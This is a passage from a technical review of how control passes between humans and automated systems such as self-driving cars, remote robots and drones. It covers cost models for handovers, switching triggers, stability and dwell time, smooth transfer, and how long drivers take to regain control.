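| Human overrides | h | p × D | h − pD |
| Both agree to a hand-over | h + a | D | h + a − D |

The best choice is the one with the lowest figure in the last column. Comparing the rows two at a time gives three thresholds:

override beats staying when D > h / p

agreed hand-over beats staying when D > h + a

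agreed hand-over beats override when D > a / (1 − p)

Banik and Hovakimyan's simulation sets the human's switching cost at 0.3 and the machine's at 0.2. If a human's attempt to override the machine has a 70% chance of success, the machine should keep control while the gain from switching to the human is below 0.43. An override is best when the gain is between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed hand-over is best above that. An override avoids the machine's switching cost, but its 30% chance of failure loses 30% of the gain on average, which is more than 0.2 once the gain exceeds 0.67.

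If p is 0.3, an override is never the best choice. It is better than leaving the machine in control only when D is above 1.0, and at those values an agreed hand-over is far better still. The machine should therefore keep control while D is below 0.5 and hand over by agreement when D is higher. In general, an override can be the best choice only if p exceeds h / (h + a), which is 0.6 here. Banik and Hovakimyan derive the same limit and advise designers not to count on overrides when p is below it, and to consider alerting the person instead.

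The conditions printed in the paper appear inconsistent with its cost table when p is low. Under the rule as the paper explains it, the machine keeps control whenever D is below h / p, which is 1.0 when p = 0.3. But at D = 0.8, for example, an agreed hand-over would lower the expected cost by 0.3.

The reason seems to lie in the proof, which appears in an earlier paper, *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025). The proof checks whether either party could do better by changing its own action while the other's stays the same. At D = 0.8 and p = 0.3, neither can, because an override would add 0.06 to the expected cost and an offer of control that the human ignores would add 0.2. They could lower the expected cost only by acting together, which the proof does not test. *Flip Co-op* does acknowledge that leaving the machine in control might not be the best of the stable outcomes.

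The difference matters when the driver is watching a film and is unlikely to notice a problem and override the car, so p is low. By the cost table, the car should request a takeover as soon as D exceeds 0.5, but under the printed rule it would keep driving until its disadvantage was twice as large.

When the human has control, the machine can take over only by agreement, which is worthwhile if the machine would save more than h + a. Small changes in their relative performance therefore do not cause a switch in either direction. The section *Can switching between two sound controllers make the system unstable?* covers this kind of gap, known as hysteresis.

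Some of the model's assumptions fit people poorly. The switching costs h and a grow with the square of the system's distance from its target, which keeps the mathematics tractable but means that a switch costs almost nothing when the system is close to its target. A driver needs about as long to put a film aside and look up when the car is in the centre of its lane as when it is drifting.

The value of p is also hard to measure. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest counting how often the person overrides the machine when it has control and has not offered to give it up. In the cost table, however, p is the chance that an override succeeds once the person attempts it. If a car makes no mistakes in a hundred trips, the driver has no reason to override it, so the count would put p at zero even if the driver would react instantly to an error.

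The two papers also interpret p differently. In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that p is below 1 because the human and the machine have different aims, and that it would rise to 1 if their aims matched exactly. In the later paper, p also depends on trust, workload and the urgency of the task. The later account is more convincing, since a tired driver can share the car's goals and still be too slow to act on them.

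### Flip-Team in simulation

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that moves only up and down and has to descend to a set altitude. They ran 1,000 flights from random starting points and added up the control and switching costs. They compared Flip-Team with two strategies that never switch and one that gives control to the human whenever the drone's error exceeds a threshold.

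| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always machine | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

A second piece of control software stood in for the human. It corrected errors faster but at a higher cost. The researchers set p in advance at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4. Each flight lasted three seconds, so a real person would hardly have had time to take over, let alone hand control back.

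According to the table, Flip-Team had a 6% lower cost than constant human control and an 11% lower cost than constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which contradicts the table. Some reduction was almost guaranteed, because Flip-Team was given the value of p, was designed to minimise the same cost that the researchers measured, and had the option of never switching. The size of the reduction is therefore more informative than its existence, and by the table's figures it is modest.

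The error-threshold rule had a higher cost than either strategy that never switched, which is harder to explain. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that such rules cause unnecessary switches because they ignore p and the cost of switching. But the threshold rule switched about half as often as Flip-Team, which weakens that explanation. The rule may have switched at bad moments. Failed override attempts may also have raised its cost, if the simulation included their cost without counting them as switches. The paper doesn't break down the cost, so we can't tell from the table.

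The paper's Flip-Team policy is also puzzling. If the machine has control early in the flight, the human keeps trying to override it, even though p is then 0.3, below the paper's own threshold of 0.6 for a worthwhile override. An agreed hand-over would have had a lower cost. The simulation is therefore weak evidence for the exact rule, although the underlying cost comparison is sound.

The answer also depends largely on the costs. *Flip Co-op* applies the method to a simulated vehicle on a path with a bend. In one case the machine drives most of the way, including the bend, and in another the human does. A designer who uses the method still has to find out what mistakes and switches cost on a real road.

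### What should trigger a switch?

Flip-Team relies on a model that predicts future costs. Other systems react to an event, to someone's performance, or to signs of the person's mental state.

| Trigger | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The car reaches roadworks | Easy to define and test | Takes no account of how well either party is coping |
| Performance | A robot falls behind its expected progress | Measures the task itself | Reacts late, and can mistake a change of plan for an error |
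| Physiology | Eye movements or brain activity suggest low attention | May warn before performance drops | Signals are noisy and differ between people |
| Model | Expected savings exceed the switching cost | Can plan ahead | Depends on estimates that may be wrong |

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, faced the problems of a performance trigger when they built EMICS, the robot controller that Panagopoulos and colleagues later improved. They smoothed out brief fluctuations in the gap between the robot's speed and the expert planner's. They set the threshold at 0.07 metres per second after replaying recordings from an earlier experiment to find the value that best matched the moments when human operators had chosen to switch.

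In a small pilot test, this threshold controller switched too often to be practical. The researchers replaced it with one that sorts the error into overlapping categories of small, medium and large. It switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing, because an operator who is backing out of a corner is probably already fixing the problem. By contrast, the threshold rule in the drone simulation switched less often than the method that beat it. How well a performance trigger works seems to depend heavily on how its designer sets the threshold and on what other information the controller uses.

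People also use triggers that are hard to program. In earlier work, Chiou and colleagues found that operators switch when performance drops, when they expect it to drop, or because they prefer a certain way of driving. For example, an operator who sees the sensor readings becoming noisy may take over before the robot makes a mistake.

A switch can be worthwhile even if the person does the task no better than the machine, because it can improve how well they monitor the machine afterwards. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy asked people in a flight simulator to watch over an automated engine monitor while they did other tasks. Participants at first missed many of the monitor's failures. One group then took over the engine task for 10 minutes at a set time, while another did so only if their monitoring had been poor. Once the automation was back in control, both groups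 caught more failures than people who had never taken over. A rule that assigns control only by who is better at the moment would have left out those 10 minutes of manual work.

Research on physiological triggers dates from about the same time. In 1995, Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA described a system that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control based on a measure of engagement calculated from brain waves. If engagement fell, the system returned the task to the person. This approach depends on the signal having one clear meaning, but a low reading could come from boredom, which more work may relieve, or from exhaustion, which it may not.

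Designers can also use information about the person to adjust control gradually. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews steering systems that change the weights on the driver's and the machine's inputs according to the driver's state. In experiments it cites, sharing control continuously through forces on the steering wheel worked better than switching abruptly between supervising and driving, and reduced drivers' workload. Gradual adjustment avoids much of the performance loss that comes with switching, but the driver has to keep steering, so it doesn't suit people who want to do something else during the trip.

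### Human, machine and mixed initiative

The party that detects a trigger need not be the one allowed to act on it. Under human initiative, only the person can start a switch. Under machine initiative, only the software can, and under mixed initiative, either can. Chiou and colleagues compared these arrangements in two experiments in which people drove a remote robot with a joypad or let it navigate by itself.

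In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena. The researchers made autonomous navigation worse in one area by adding noise to the robot's laser sensor. In another area, they distracted the operator with a puzzle about rotated 3D shapes. In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through a university building to look for hazard signs and stuffed animals that represented victims. An unmapped box and shiny surfaces interfered with the robot's navigation, and operators had to mark their finds on a floor plan.

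| Experiment | Who could start a switch | Completion time | Switches per run | Switches started by software | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Human only | 418.5 s | 10.4 | 0 | 43.6 |
| Simulated robot | Machine only | 392.3 s | 3.1 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Simulated robot | Either | 374.2 s | 13.6 | 1.3 | 33.2 |
| Real robot | Nobody (joypad only) | 366.3 s | 0 | 0 | 38.9 |
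| Real robot | Human only | 327.9 s | 9.1 | 0 | 25.9 |
| Real robot | Either | 349.5 s | 15.1 | 3.4 | 29.9 |

With the simulated robot, mixed initiative was the fastest arrangement. Both arrangements in which the software could switch control were faster than human initiative, with lower reported workload and quicker answers to the puzzles. However, the figures for human initiative came from an experiment the same people had done seven months earlier, so they had already practised when they tried the other arrangements. Chiou and colleagues accept that learning may have contributed to the improvement.

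Under mixed initiative, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and none for four people. It is also hard to see how so few interventions could have saved 44 seconds by themselves. They may have helped indirectly, because operators felt able to leave the robot alone during the puzzle. One participant said the robot would still do something useful if ignored completely.

Runs were faster under machine initiative, with about three switches each, than under human initiative, with about ten. Operators who switched often under human initiative also did so under mixed initiative, and the number of switches showed no link to performance in either arrangement. Many of the operators' switches were probably a matter of personal style. But an operator who can't switch loses the chance to anticipate a problem that the software has not detected.

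The experiment with the real robot was a fairer comparison because the researchers varied the order of the arrangements between participants. Here participants finished significantly faster with human initiative than when driving by joypad alone. Completion time with mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. With 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

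Each run had six more switches under mixed initiative than under human initiative, which may help explain what went wrong. The software started 3.4 switches, and operators started about 2.6 more than they did under human initiative. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, which set off the conflict over detours described in the previous section. Participants said the software was sometimes intrusive, and some thought it unnecessary because switching by hand was easy.

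Runs in which the software switched more often also took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or the software may have intervened more for those who were already struggling. A short minimum dwell time, a pause of a couple of seconds after each switch, did not prevent the conflict. Chiou and colleagues propose that the software should infer what the operator is trying to do, and that the two should be able to negotiate a switch instead of overriding each other.

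For a robot with an attentive operator, the evidence favours letting the human start most switches. Chiou and colleagues still see a use for letting the robot start a switch when the operator can't, for instance because the radio link has failed or the operator is incapacitated, but their experiments did not include those situations.

### When the human cannot act in time

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese researcher of human-machine systems, has made the best-known case for machine authority in such situations. He argues that who has authority should depend on the circumstances, and that the machine should sometimes be able to take control without permission. Many designers hold that a human must always have the final say over automation, but Inagaki objects that the final say is useful only if the person can exercise it.

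One of Inagaki's main examples is an engine failure during take-off. Pilots calculate a speed, known as V1, beyond which they should continue the take-off because there may not be enough runway left to stop. If an engine fails well before V1, the crew has time to understand the problem and brake, but if it fails just before, they may have about a second. An aircraft at 140 knots covers 72 metres a second, so a correct decision to stop becomes dangerous if it comes late. In Inagaki's analysis, the pilot should make the decision in some situations, but the computer should be able to act when the failure comes too close to V1 for a reliable human response.

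In 2012, Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan made a more general argument using probabilities. To see why timing matters, suppose a car's software detects what may be a stationary lorry ahead. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that a crash does 1,000 units of harm, needless hard braking does 50, and automatic braking always prevents the crash.

| Time before possible impact | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that the driver acts in time if the danger is real | Expected harm from needless braking | Expected harm that braking prevents |
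|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 90% | 99% | 45 | 1 |
| 1 second | 20% | 10% | 10 | 720 |

The software should leave the driver in control four seconds before impact, perhaps with a warning, and brake one second before impact. Waiting gives the software better evidence about the danger, while the driver's chance of dealing with it nearly disappears. The software should therefore often wait until the last moment when braking still works, provided it can identify that moment accurately.

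The argument depends on the machine detecting danger correctly. If a faulty sensor makes the software detect, with high confidence, a lorry that doesn't exist, the car will brake hard on an open motorway, and the driver will have no time to override it. An emergency brake that acts for a second or two and then releases can do less damage in such an error than a system that keeps control until it no longer detects danger.

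The same reasoning applies when the machine already has control. If the film-watching driver has only two seconds to respond, Flip-Team's p is close to zero, so attempting an override adds a cost and saves almost nothing. Even an agreed hand-over would fail, because D assumes the driver can control the car when they receive it. The car has to keep driving or stop by itself, even if a prepared driver would have handled the roadworks better.

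## Can switching between two sound controllers make the system unstable?

The rules in the previous section are for judging one switch at a time. A series of switches can do harm even when each one looks worthwhile, because the car may still be swaying from one switch when the next one comes.

A controller is stable if it brings the system back after a disturbance. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car half a metre off the centre of its lane. A stable controller steers it back, perhaps overshooting a few times on the way. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, put this in a formula:

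deviation after t seconds ≤ M × e^(−βt) × starting deviation

Here β sets how fast the deviation dies away, and M, which is at least 1, sets how far it may grow before then. A driver and a lane-keeping system can each meet this standard, but the car can still swing further and further off course when they take turns steering.

### Two stable controllers that fail together

Suppose two numbers, x1 and x2, describe how far a system is from its target. For a car, they might be scaled versions of its sideways offset and its heading error. Both should be zero. Each controller has a matrix that sets how fast the two numbers change:

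A1 = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]]

A2 = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]]

With controller 1, for example, x1 changes at a rate of −0.1 × x1 + x2, and x2 changes at a rate of −10 × x1 − 0.1 × x2. Each controller is stable alone, because the state circles zero on an ellipse that shrinks by about 5% every quarter turn, or half a second.

Now let controller 1 act whenever x1 and x2 have opposite signs, and controller 2 the rest of the time.

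| Time | Controller in the half second before | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | – | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 1 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 1.0 s | 2 | −9.1 | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 1 | 0 | 27 |
| 2.0 s | 2 | 82 | 0 |

Controller 1 moves the state around a tall, narrow ellipse, and controller 2 moves it around a wide, flat one. The switching rule uses only the parts of each ellipse that lead away from zero. As a result, the deviation roughly triples every quarter turn and reaches 82 times its initial size after two seconds.

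If the two controllers swap places in the rule, the deviation shrinks to 30% of its size every quarter turn, far faster than with either controller alone. The switches are just as frequent but happen at better moments. Nobody would write the harmful rule on purpose, but a driver who grabs the wheel at each swing of the car and then lets go could follow something like it by accident.

### Energy measures and dwell time

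Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the system is on target and positive everywhere else. If it keeps falling, the system settles, as a pendulum does when friction drains its energy. The two controllers in the example have these measures:

V1 = 10 × x1² + x2²

V2 = x1² + 10 × x2²

V1 falls at a rate of 0.2 per second under controller 1, and V2 falls at the same rate under controller 2. But the two measures can have different values for the same state. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, V1 is 10 and V2 is 1. Switching from controller 2 to controller 1 at that moment raises the measured energy tenfold, although the car's state has not changed.

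Let λ be the rate at which the energy falls and μ the largest factor by which a switch can raise it. After T seconds under one controller, a fraction e^(−λT) of the energy remains, and the next switch multiplies that by μ at most. The energy falls from one switch to the next if:

μ × e^(−λT) < 1, which means T > ln(μ) / λ

The dwell time T is the time a system stays under one controller before it switches again. With μ = 10 and λ = 0.2, T has to exceed 11.5 seconds.

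Not every turn has to last that long. After N switches in t seconds, the energy is at most μ^N × e^(−λt) times its starting value, so a long calm period can make up for a few quick switches. *Visual Tracking with Intermittent Visibility* (2024) gives the usual definition of an average dwell time, τ:

number of switches in t seconds ≤ N0 + t / τ

N0 is the fixed number of extra switches allowed in a burst. If τ exceeds ln(μ) / λ, the system is stable, although the burst can increase the deviation before it shrinks.

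The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, swapping controllers every 0.99 seconds is also stable, because each controller completes exactly half a turn and leaves the deviation about 9% smaller. But swapping every 11.4 seconds, just under the limit, is unstable, because each controller completes five and three-quarter turns and the switches happen at the worst moments. A designer who can't control the timing would therefore gain almost nothing by looking for a shorter limit here. In other systems, the limit may be much longer than needed, because it depends on which energy measures the designer chose.

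If both controllers lower the same energy measure, μ is 1 and ln(μ) is 0, so the system can switch at any time. According to Shorten and colleagues, a linear switched system is stable under every possible switching pattern exactly when such a common measure exists. That measure can have a very complicated shape, so a computer search may miss it. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) offers a weaker assurance that is easier to obtain. By one of its theorems, stable linear controllers always have some dwell time long enough to keep the system stable, and software can calculate one.

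### A driver and a lane-keeping system

*The modeling of transfer of steering between automated vehicle and human driver* (Kaustubh, Willemsen and Mazo, 2016) applied this theory to a case much like the roadworks. A car keeps its lane by itself until the driver sees damage or construction ahead, takes over the steering and changes lanes. Cruise control holds the speed throughout, and there is no car in front.

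Their lane-keeping model steers according to the sideways error expected 50 metres ahead and how fast that error is changing. Their driver model uses a look-ahead distance of 15 metres and includes the delays of nerves and muscles. It also has a gain, which sets how forcefully the driver corrects errors. The researchers call the driver relaxed at a gain of 1 and stressed at a gain of 3. They simplified both models to linear ones for the stability calculation.

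The calculation gave an average dwell time of at least 5.13 seconds. One party can have a shorter turn if the other has a longer one. Kaustubh's earlier thesis, *The design and analysis of steering interactions* (2014), limited the automated turn to 1.5 seconds, so the driver's turn had to last at least 2 × 5.13 − 1.5 = 8.76 seconds.

Kaustubh and colleagues then simulated a three-metre lane change in two 30-second runs. In the first, control switched between the car and the driver every second. In the second, the car steered for 5 seconds, the driver for 15 and the car for another 10, an average of 10 seconds per turn. The sideways acceleration kept oscillating in the first run but soon died away in the second.

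In the fast run, the car kept oscillating, but the oscillation did not grow out of control. This fits the theory, since a dwell time below the limit removes the guarantee of stability but doesn't prove instability. The researchers tested no dwell times between 1 and 10 seconds, so the runs can't show whether problems begin near 5.13 seconds.

When control changed hands 10 seconds or more into the lane change, a driver with a gain of 2 produced severe oscillations. A driver with a gain of 1.2 steered more calmly, and looking further ahead helped both. The gain that kept the car within 0.3 metres of its path fell from 2 at 90 km/h to 1.2 at 120 km/h. A single dwell time can't account for the effects of timing, gain, speed and how far ahead the driver looks.

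Frequent changes also cause problems when a lane-keeping system never gives up control completely. In one set of simulations, a person steered with a joystick while the lane-keeping system added its own correction. As the minimum time between lane changes got shorter, the person and the system worked against each other more often and both steered harder.

### When one switch is too many

Stability concerns what happens in the long run, but a car may have less than a metre to spare on either side. In the matrix example, the deviation can triple after a single switch before it shrinks. With the same growth, a car that is 40 centimetres off centre when the driver takes over could swing out to 1.2 metres and hit a lorry in the next lane, even though the system is stable.

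*Switching from autopilot to the driver* (Ramanathan Venkita, Nijmeijer and colleagues, 2019) models the driver and the car as linear systems, calculates an upper bound on the swing after a switch, and compares that bound with acceptable limits. In simulations, the resulting safety indicator correctly reflected how different system properties affected safety, though it was slightly too cautious.

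The bound suits a consequence constraint better than dwell time does, because the harm depends on how far the car swings. But the bound is conservative, so the indicator could reject some hand-overs that would have been safe. It can also use only what designers know about the driver in advance, which won't include what the driver was doing a minute earlier.

### Preventing rapid back-and-forth switching

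A system with a single threshold can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Suppose a car hands the steering to the driver when its confidence in reading the lane markings drops below 60%, and takes it back when confidence rises above 60%. If worn markings make confidence fluctuate between 58% and 62%, the steering switches between car and driver each time confidence crosses 60%.

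Hysteresis prevents this repeated switching by setting a different threshold for each direction. The car might hand over the steering below 60% but take it back only above 80%, so the same wobble causes only one switch. The switching costs in Flip-Team create a similar gap.

The gap also creates a minimum dwell time if the signal's rate of change is limited. If confidence changes by at most 5 percentage points per second, it takes at least 4 seconds to go from 60% to 80%. To guarantee a dwell time of 5.13 seconds, the designer would need a gap of about 26 points. But a wider gap may leave control for longer with the party that is now doing worse.

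Hysteresis can't break a cycle that the switch itself causes. For example, the driver might slow down at the worn markings, which raises the car's confidence above 80%. The car then takes over and speeds up, and its confidence drops again. A wider gap between the thresholds only slows this cycle.

Disagreement about the goal can cause a similar cycle, as it did between the remote robot's operators and its software. On the Boeing 737 MAX, pilots and software repeatedly moved the trim in opposite directions, as described in *How have hand-overs failed in real accidents?* In such cases, the system needs a way to decide which goal to follow.

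### Making the transfer smooth

Two controllers may want different steering angles at the moment of transfer. Suppose the car is in a bend with the wheel at 3 degrees, and the controller about to take over would hold it at 1 degree. An instant switch makes the wheel jump by 2 degrees. To avoid the jump, the new controller can start at 3 degrees and fade out the difference:

steering command = new controller's angle + 2 degrees × e^(−t/T)

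Here t is the time since the transfer, and T sets how slowly the difference fades. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. It is easier when the machine takes over, because software can start from the driver's current angle. A driver who takes over may not know what angle the machine was holding.

Bumpless transfer doesn't guarantee stability, because it removes the jolt at a switch without giving the system time to settle. In the matrix example, x1 and x2 never jump, but the system still diverges. Kaustubh and colleagues also carried every physical value over unchanged at each switch, and their simulated car still oscillated.

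A more gradual method lets the driver and the system steer together for a while. *Highly Automated Driving* (Van Dintel, 2019) compared this method with an abrupt switch in a moving-base simulator. Thirty drivers did another task while the car drove at 100 km/h, and then had 5 or 7 seconds to take over and deal with an obstacle. With the abrupt method, the system switched off completely once the driver applied more than 2 newton-metres of torque to the wheel, pushed the brake past a tenth of its range or pressed a button. With the gradual method, the driver's steering or braking reduced the system's force on the wheel to a guiding level.

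Drivers held a steadier position in the lane with the gradual method, but on average passed closer to obstacles. The driver and the system also pushed against each other more in the urgent takeovers. One likely reason is that the system planned every lane change to last four seconds, however urgent it was. The guidance helped drivers settle but limited how sharply they could swerve, so a gradual hand-over is better suited to a planned motorway exit than to an emergency such as a concrete block in the lane.

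Software can also manage the transition. *Multiple Controller Switching Concept for Human-Machine Shared Control* describes a lane-keeping system with two controllers, each with its own goals, and a supervisor that shifts authority smoothly between them. A Lyapunov argument supports the stability of the whole system, including the driver, but it holds only to the extent that the real driver steers like the driver model.

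### Falling back on a verified controller

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one that engineers have verified is safe. A supervisor switches to the verified controller when the other is about to do something unsafe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses dwell time to decide when to switch back, so that the system settles first. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) applies similar rules to the speed of self-driving cars and proves that the switched system is stable.

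In *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades* (2013), Kloos and Majumdar calculated how long the safe controller must stay in charge under such a rule. Their supervisor can delay a return to the new, unverified controller, but never a switch to the safe one. If an emergency can cut the new controller's turn to a single time step, the safe controller must then stay in charge for almost twice the average dwell time. A more flexible version of the rule uses the actual length of each turn, so that the return is delayed no longer than necessary.

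In one example, a supervisor that considered only immediate safety used the new controller 75% of the time, but the system became unstable. With an average dwell time of about 35 seconds, the system was stable but used the new controller only 6% of the time. No rule with the same dwell time could have done much better.

Their other example, a controller that steers a bicycle, needed an average dwell time of only 27 milliseconds. In tests with recurring disturbances, it used the preferred controller 71% to 82% of the time, which was more than 99% of the time that doing so was safe. Waiting therefore barely reduces use of the preferred controller if the system settles much faster than new disturbances arrive. A car and driver that need about five seconds between switches will often meet the next bend or lorry before that time is up.

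### Blending and leading instead of switching

With shared control, the designer can avoid switching. If the two matrices are blended in fixed, equal parts, the state moves in a circle instead of an ellipse, and the deviation shrinks steadily by almost 10% per second. Blending doesn't always help, though, because some pairs of stable controllers become unstable when averaged.

The advantage also depends on keeping the weights fixed. Shorten and colleagues describe a close mathematical link between switching among linear systems and mixing them in changing proportions. Rapid switching can approximate any mixture arbitrarily closely, so changing the weights freely can cause the same instability as switching freely.

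In simulations for *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017), fixed weights that helped the car follow its path made it worse at avoiding obstacles, and vice versa. The researchers therefore had the software adjust the weights, giving the machine more when the driver agreed with it and the driver more when they disagreed. Because the software inferred the driver's intention from the last second of steering, it detected changes one second late, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

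A third arrangement, leader-follower control, treats steering as a game in which the human moves first and the machine chooses its best response. Provan and Sohége (2018), in *Comparison of Control and Cooperation Frameworks for Blended Autonomy*, compared it with switching and with two kinds of blending. They simulated a car that had to change lanes and return, and tested what happened when the human gave no input and when a one-second false signal disturbed whichever party had the larger role.

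| Arrangement | How it works | No human input | False signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower | Human and machine alternate every second | Small error | Large swerve, then accurate but jerky steering |
| Switching | Human steers unless the predicted path looks bad | Large error | Small swerve, some jerkiness |
| Human-led blend | Machine's weight grows with the error | Large error | Marked swerve, smooth recovery |
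| Machine-led blend | Human's weight grows with the error | Small error | Marked swerve, smooth recovery |

The machine-led blend performed best overall, including when the human was on a collision course and when the human's or the machine's signal arrived a second or two late. But every arrangement performed catastrophically if the final steering command reached the wheels half a second late.

Provan and Sohége conclude that the machine should have the main role if it is accurate. In their tests the machine always knew the correct path, so they could hardly have found otherwise. A machine that misread the cones at the roadworks would have the main role while following the wrong path. The "human" was a second piece of control software with slightly different priorities, so the comparison is also weak evidence of how people react to a steering wheel that moves against them.

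The switching rule is also uncertain, because the text has the human steer while the predicted path is good, but the printed formula gives the human control when it is bad. The behaviour Provan and Sohége describe fits the text. Switching still had a clear benefit in their results, since a party with full control can steer exactly as it intends, whereas blending two conflicting plans may produce a path that follows neither.

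### Do people behave like the models?

Most of the driver models in these studies are linear, so the modelled driver steers twice as hard if the error doubles. The models are also fixed, so they don't capture changes in how real drivers steer.

The change can come at the moment of takeover. In a study led by Holly Russell and reported by Stanford Bio-X, drivers had trouble adjusting when they took back control under changed driving conditions. They wobbled the wheel to correct for steering too much or too little, but still made their turns. This fits the finding by Burden and colleagues that people learn an approximate inverse of the machine they control and need time to relearn it.

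If drivers correct errors more slowly just after a takeover, λ is smaller than the model assumes. Halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the required dwell time from 11.5 seconds to 23. If a driver who has just stopped watching a film makes the swaying worse at first, the energy rises and no λ applies to those seconds. *Visual Tracking with Intermittent Visibility* deals with systems that pass through unstable phases, and counts only the time spent in stable ones towards its version of dwell time. For a car, a designer would also need to know how fast the error grows while the driver is unsettled, and how long that lasts.

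The models can also be too pessimistic, because they are fixed and a real driver can adapt. The driver might notice that the car keeps switching control, hold the wheel firmly and turn the automation off.

Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, allow for some of this variation. They model a driver who shifts at random between finding the task easy and finding it hard, and the software can only estimate which applies. The software adds its own acceleration or braking to the driver's, and they prove that this limits, in a statistical sense, how much speed disturbances grow as they pass to the car behind. A gentler version leaves more control to the driver but is somewhat less stable.

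This guarantee is more realistic than one that assumes the driver never changes, but it still assumes the driver has only two states and known odds of moving between them. Wu and colleagues tested it in simulations based on recorded traffic, and it covers speed but not steering. Van Dintel's experiment involved real people, but each takeover was a separate event. None of these studies shows how often control can pass between a real driver and a real car before the car becomes unstable. A figure such as 5.13 seconds is a starting point for tests with people, and shouldn't go into a car as a safety limit by itself.

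### Letting the driver override at once

A strict minimum dwell time can also block an urgent takeover, and a stability proof could not justify that delay. Suppose the car took over the steering one second ago at 100 km/h, and the driver now sees a worker step out from behind the cones. If the system enforced a dwell time of 5.13 seconds, the driver would have to wait another 4.13 seconds, during which the car would travel 115 metres.

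A few overrides can be exempted from the dwell time within the burst allowance, N0. Even then, each badly timed switch in the matrix example can multiply the deviation by about three, so two in quick succession could turn a drift of 20 centimetres into one of about two metres. The car would still settle eventually, but it might leave its lane first. If there is no limit on the exemptions, stability is no longer guaranteed.

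It is better to let the driver take over at once and delay the machine's return, as Kloos and Majumdar's supervisor does. With the figures from Kaustubh's thesis, a driver who overrides after 1.5 seconds would keep control for at least 8.76 seconds. If the driver presses the button to hand back control sooner, the car can delay the switch for a few seconds. Delaying a handback is usually much safer than refusing a takeover, because the person left in control has just been steering.

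The comparison with a fallback supervisor is imperfect because the Simplex architecture passes control to a verified controller, while an override passes it to an unverified person. Delaying the machine's return to control limits the number of switches but doesn't improve the driver's steering.

The machine may also need an exemption from the dwell time, for instance if the driver faints two seconds after taking over. If both sides have exemptions, the dwell time no longer limits the switching. The car could use its exemption to bring itself to a minimal risk condition and not resume the trip. The switching would then end, unless the driver takes over again during the stop.

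Designers can also shorten the required wait by making the machine steer more like the driver. The closer the two energy measures are, the smaller μ becomes. If μ fell from 10 to 2 in the matrix example, the required average dwell time would drop from 11.5 seconds to 3.5.

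## How quickly and how well can a person take control back?

The stability calculations start once the driver is steering. Before that, a driver who was watching a film has to notice the request to take over, get their hands on the wheel and work out what is ahead. They may then steer badly for a while. Reaction time ends when the driver looks at the road or touches the wheel. Takeover time ends when they first steer or brake on purpose. Recovery time ends when they are steering steadily again.

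Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in cars for *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that researchers often confuse getting into position to drive with starting to drive. An international standard measures takeover time from the request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers count a hand on the wheel as the start, and others count the first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues chose the deliberate input, which studies usually register when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel. They cite experiments in which the time to get into position hardly varied between situations, perhaps because it is close to a reflex, so most of the variation in takeover time must come from what the driver does next.

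### How long takeovers take

For real roads, Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported. The mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. These were test cars with trained drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figures show how fast an alert professional can act but are little guide to how fast somebody watching a film would.

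Most other evidence comes from simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one fast experiment, people took 0.87 seconds when they only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. In the slowest, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

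The drivers with the countdown could have acted sooner. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to take over quickly from the motivation to do so. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over.

The researchers also compared conditions within the same study, which helps isolate the effect of a single change. The time budget in the table is the time from the request until the machine reaches its limit.

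| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
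| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may react more slowly but take over sooner than they need to because they are more cautious.

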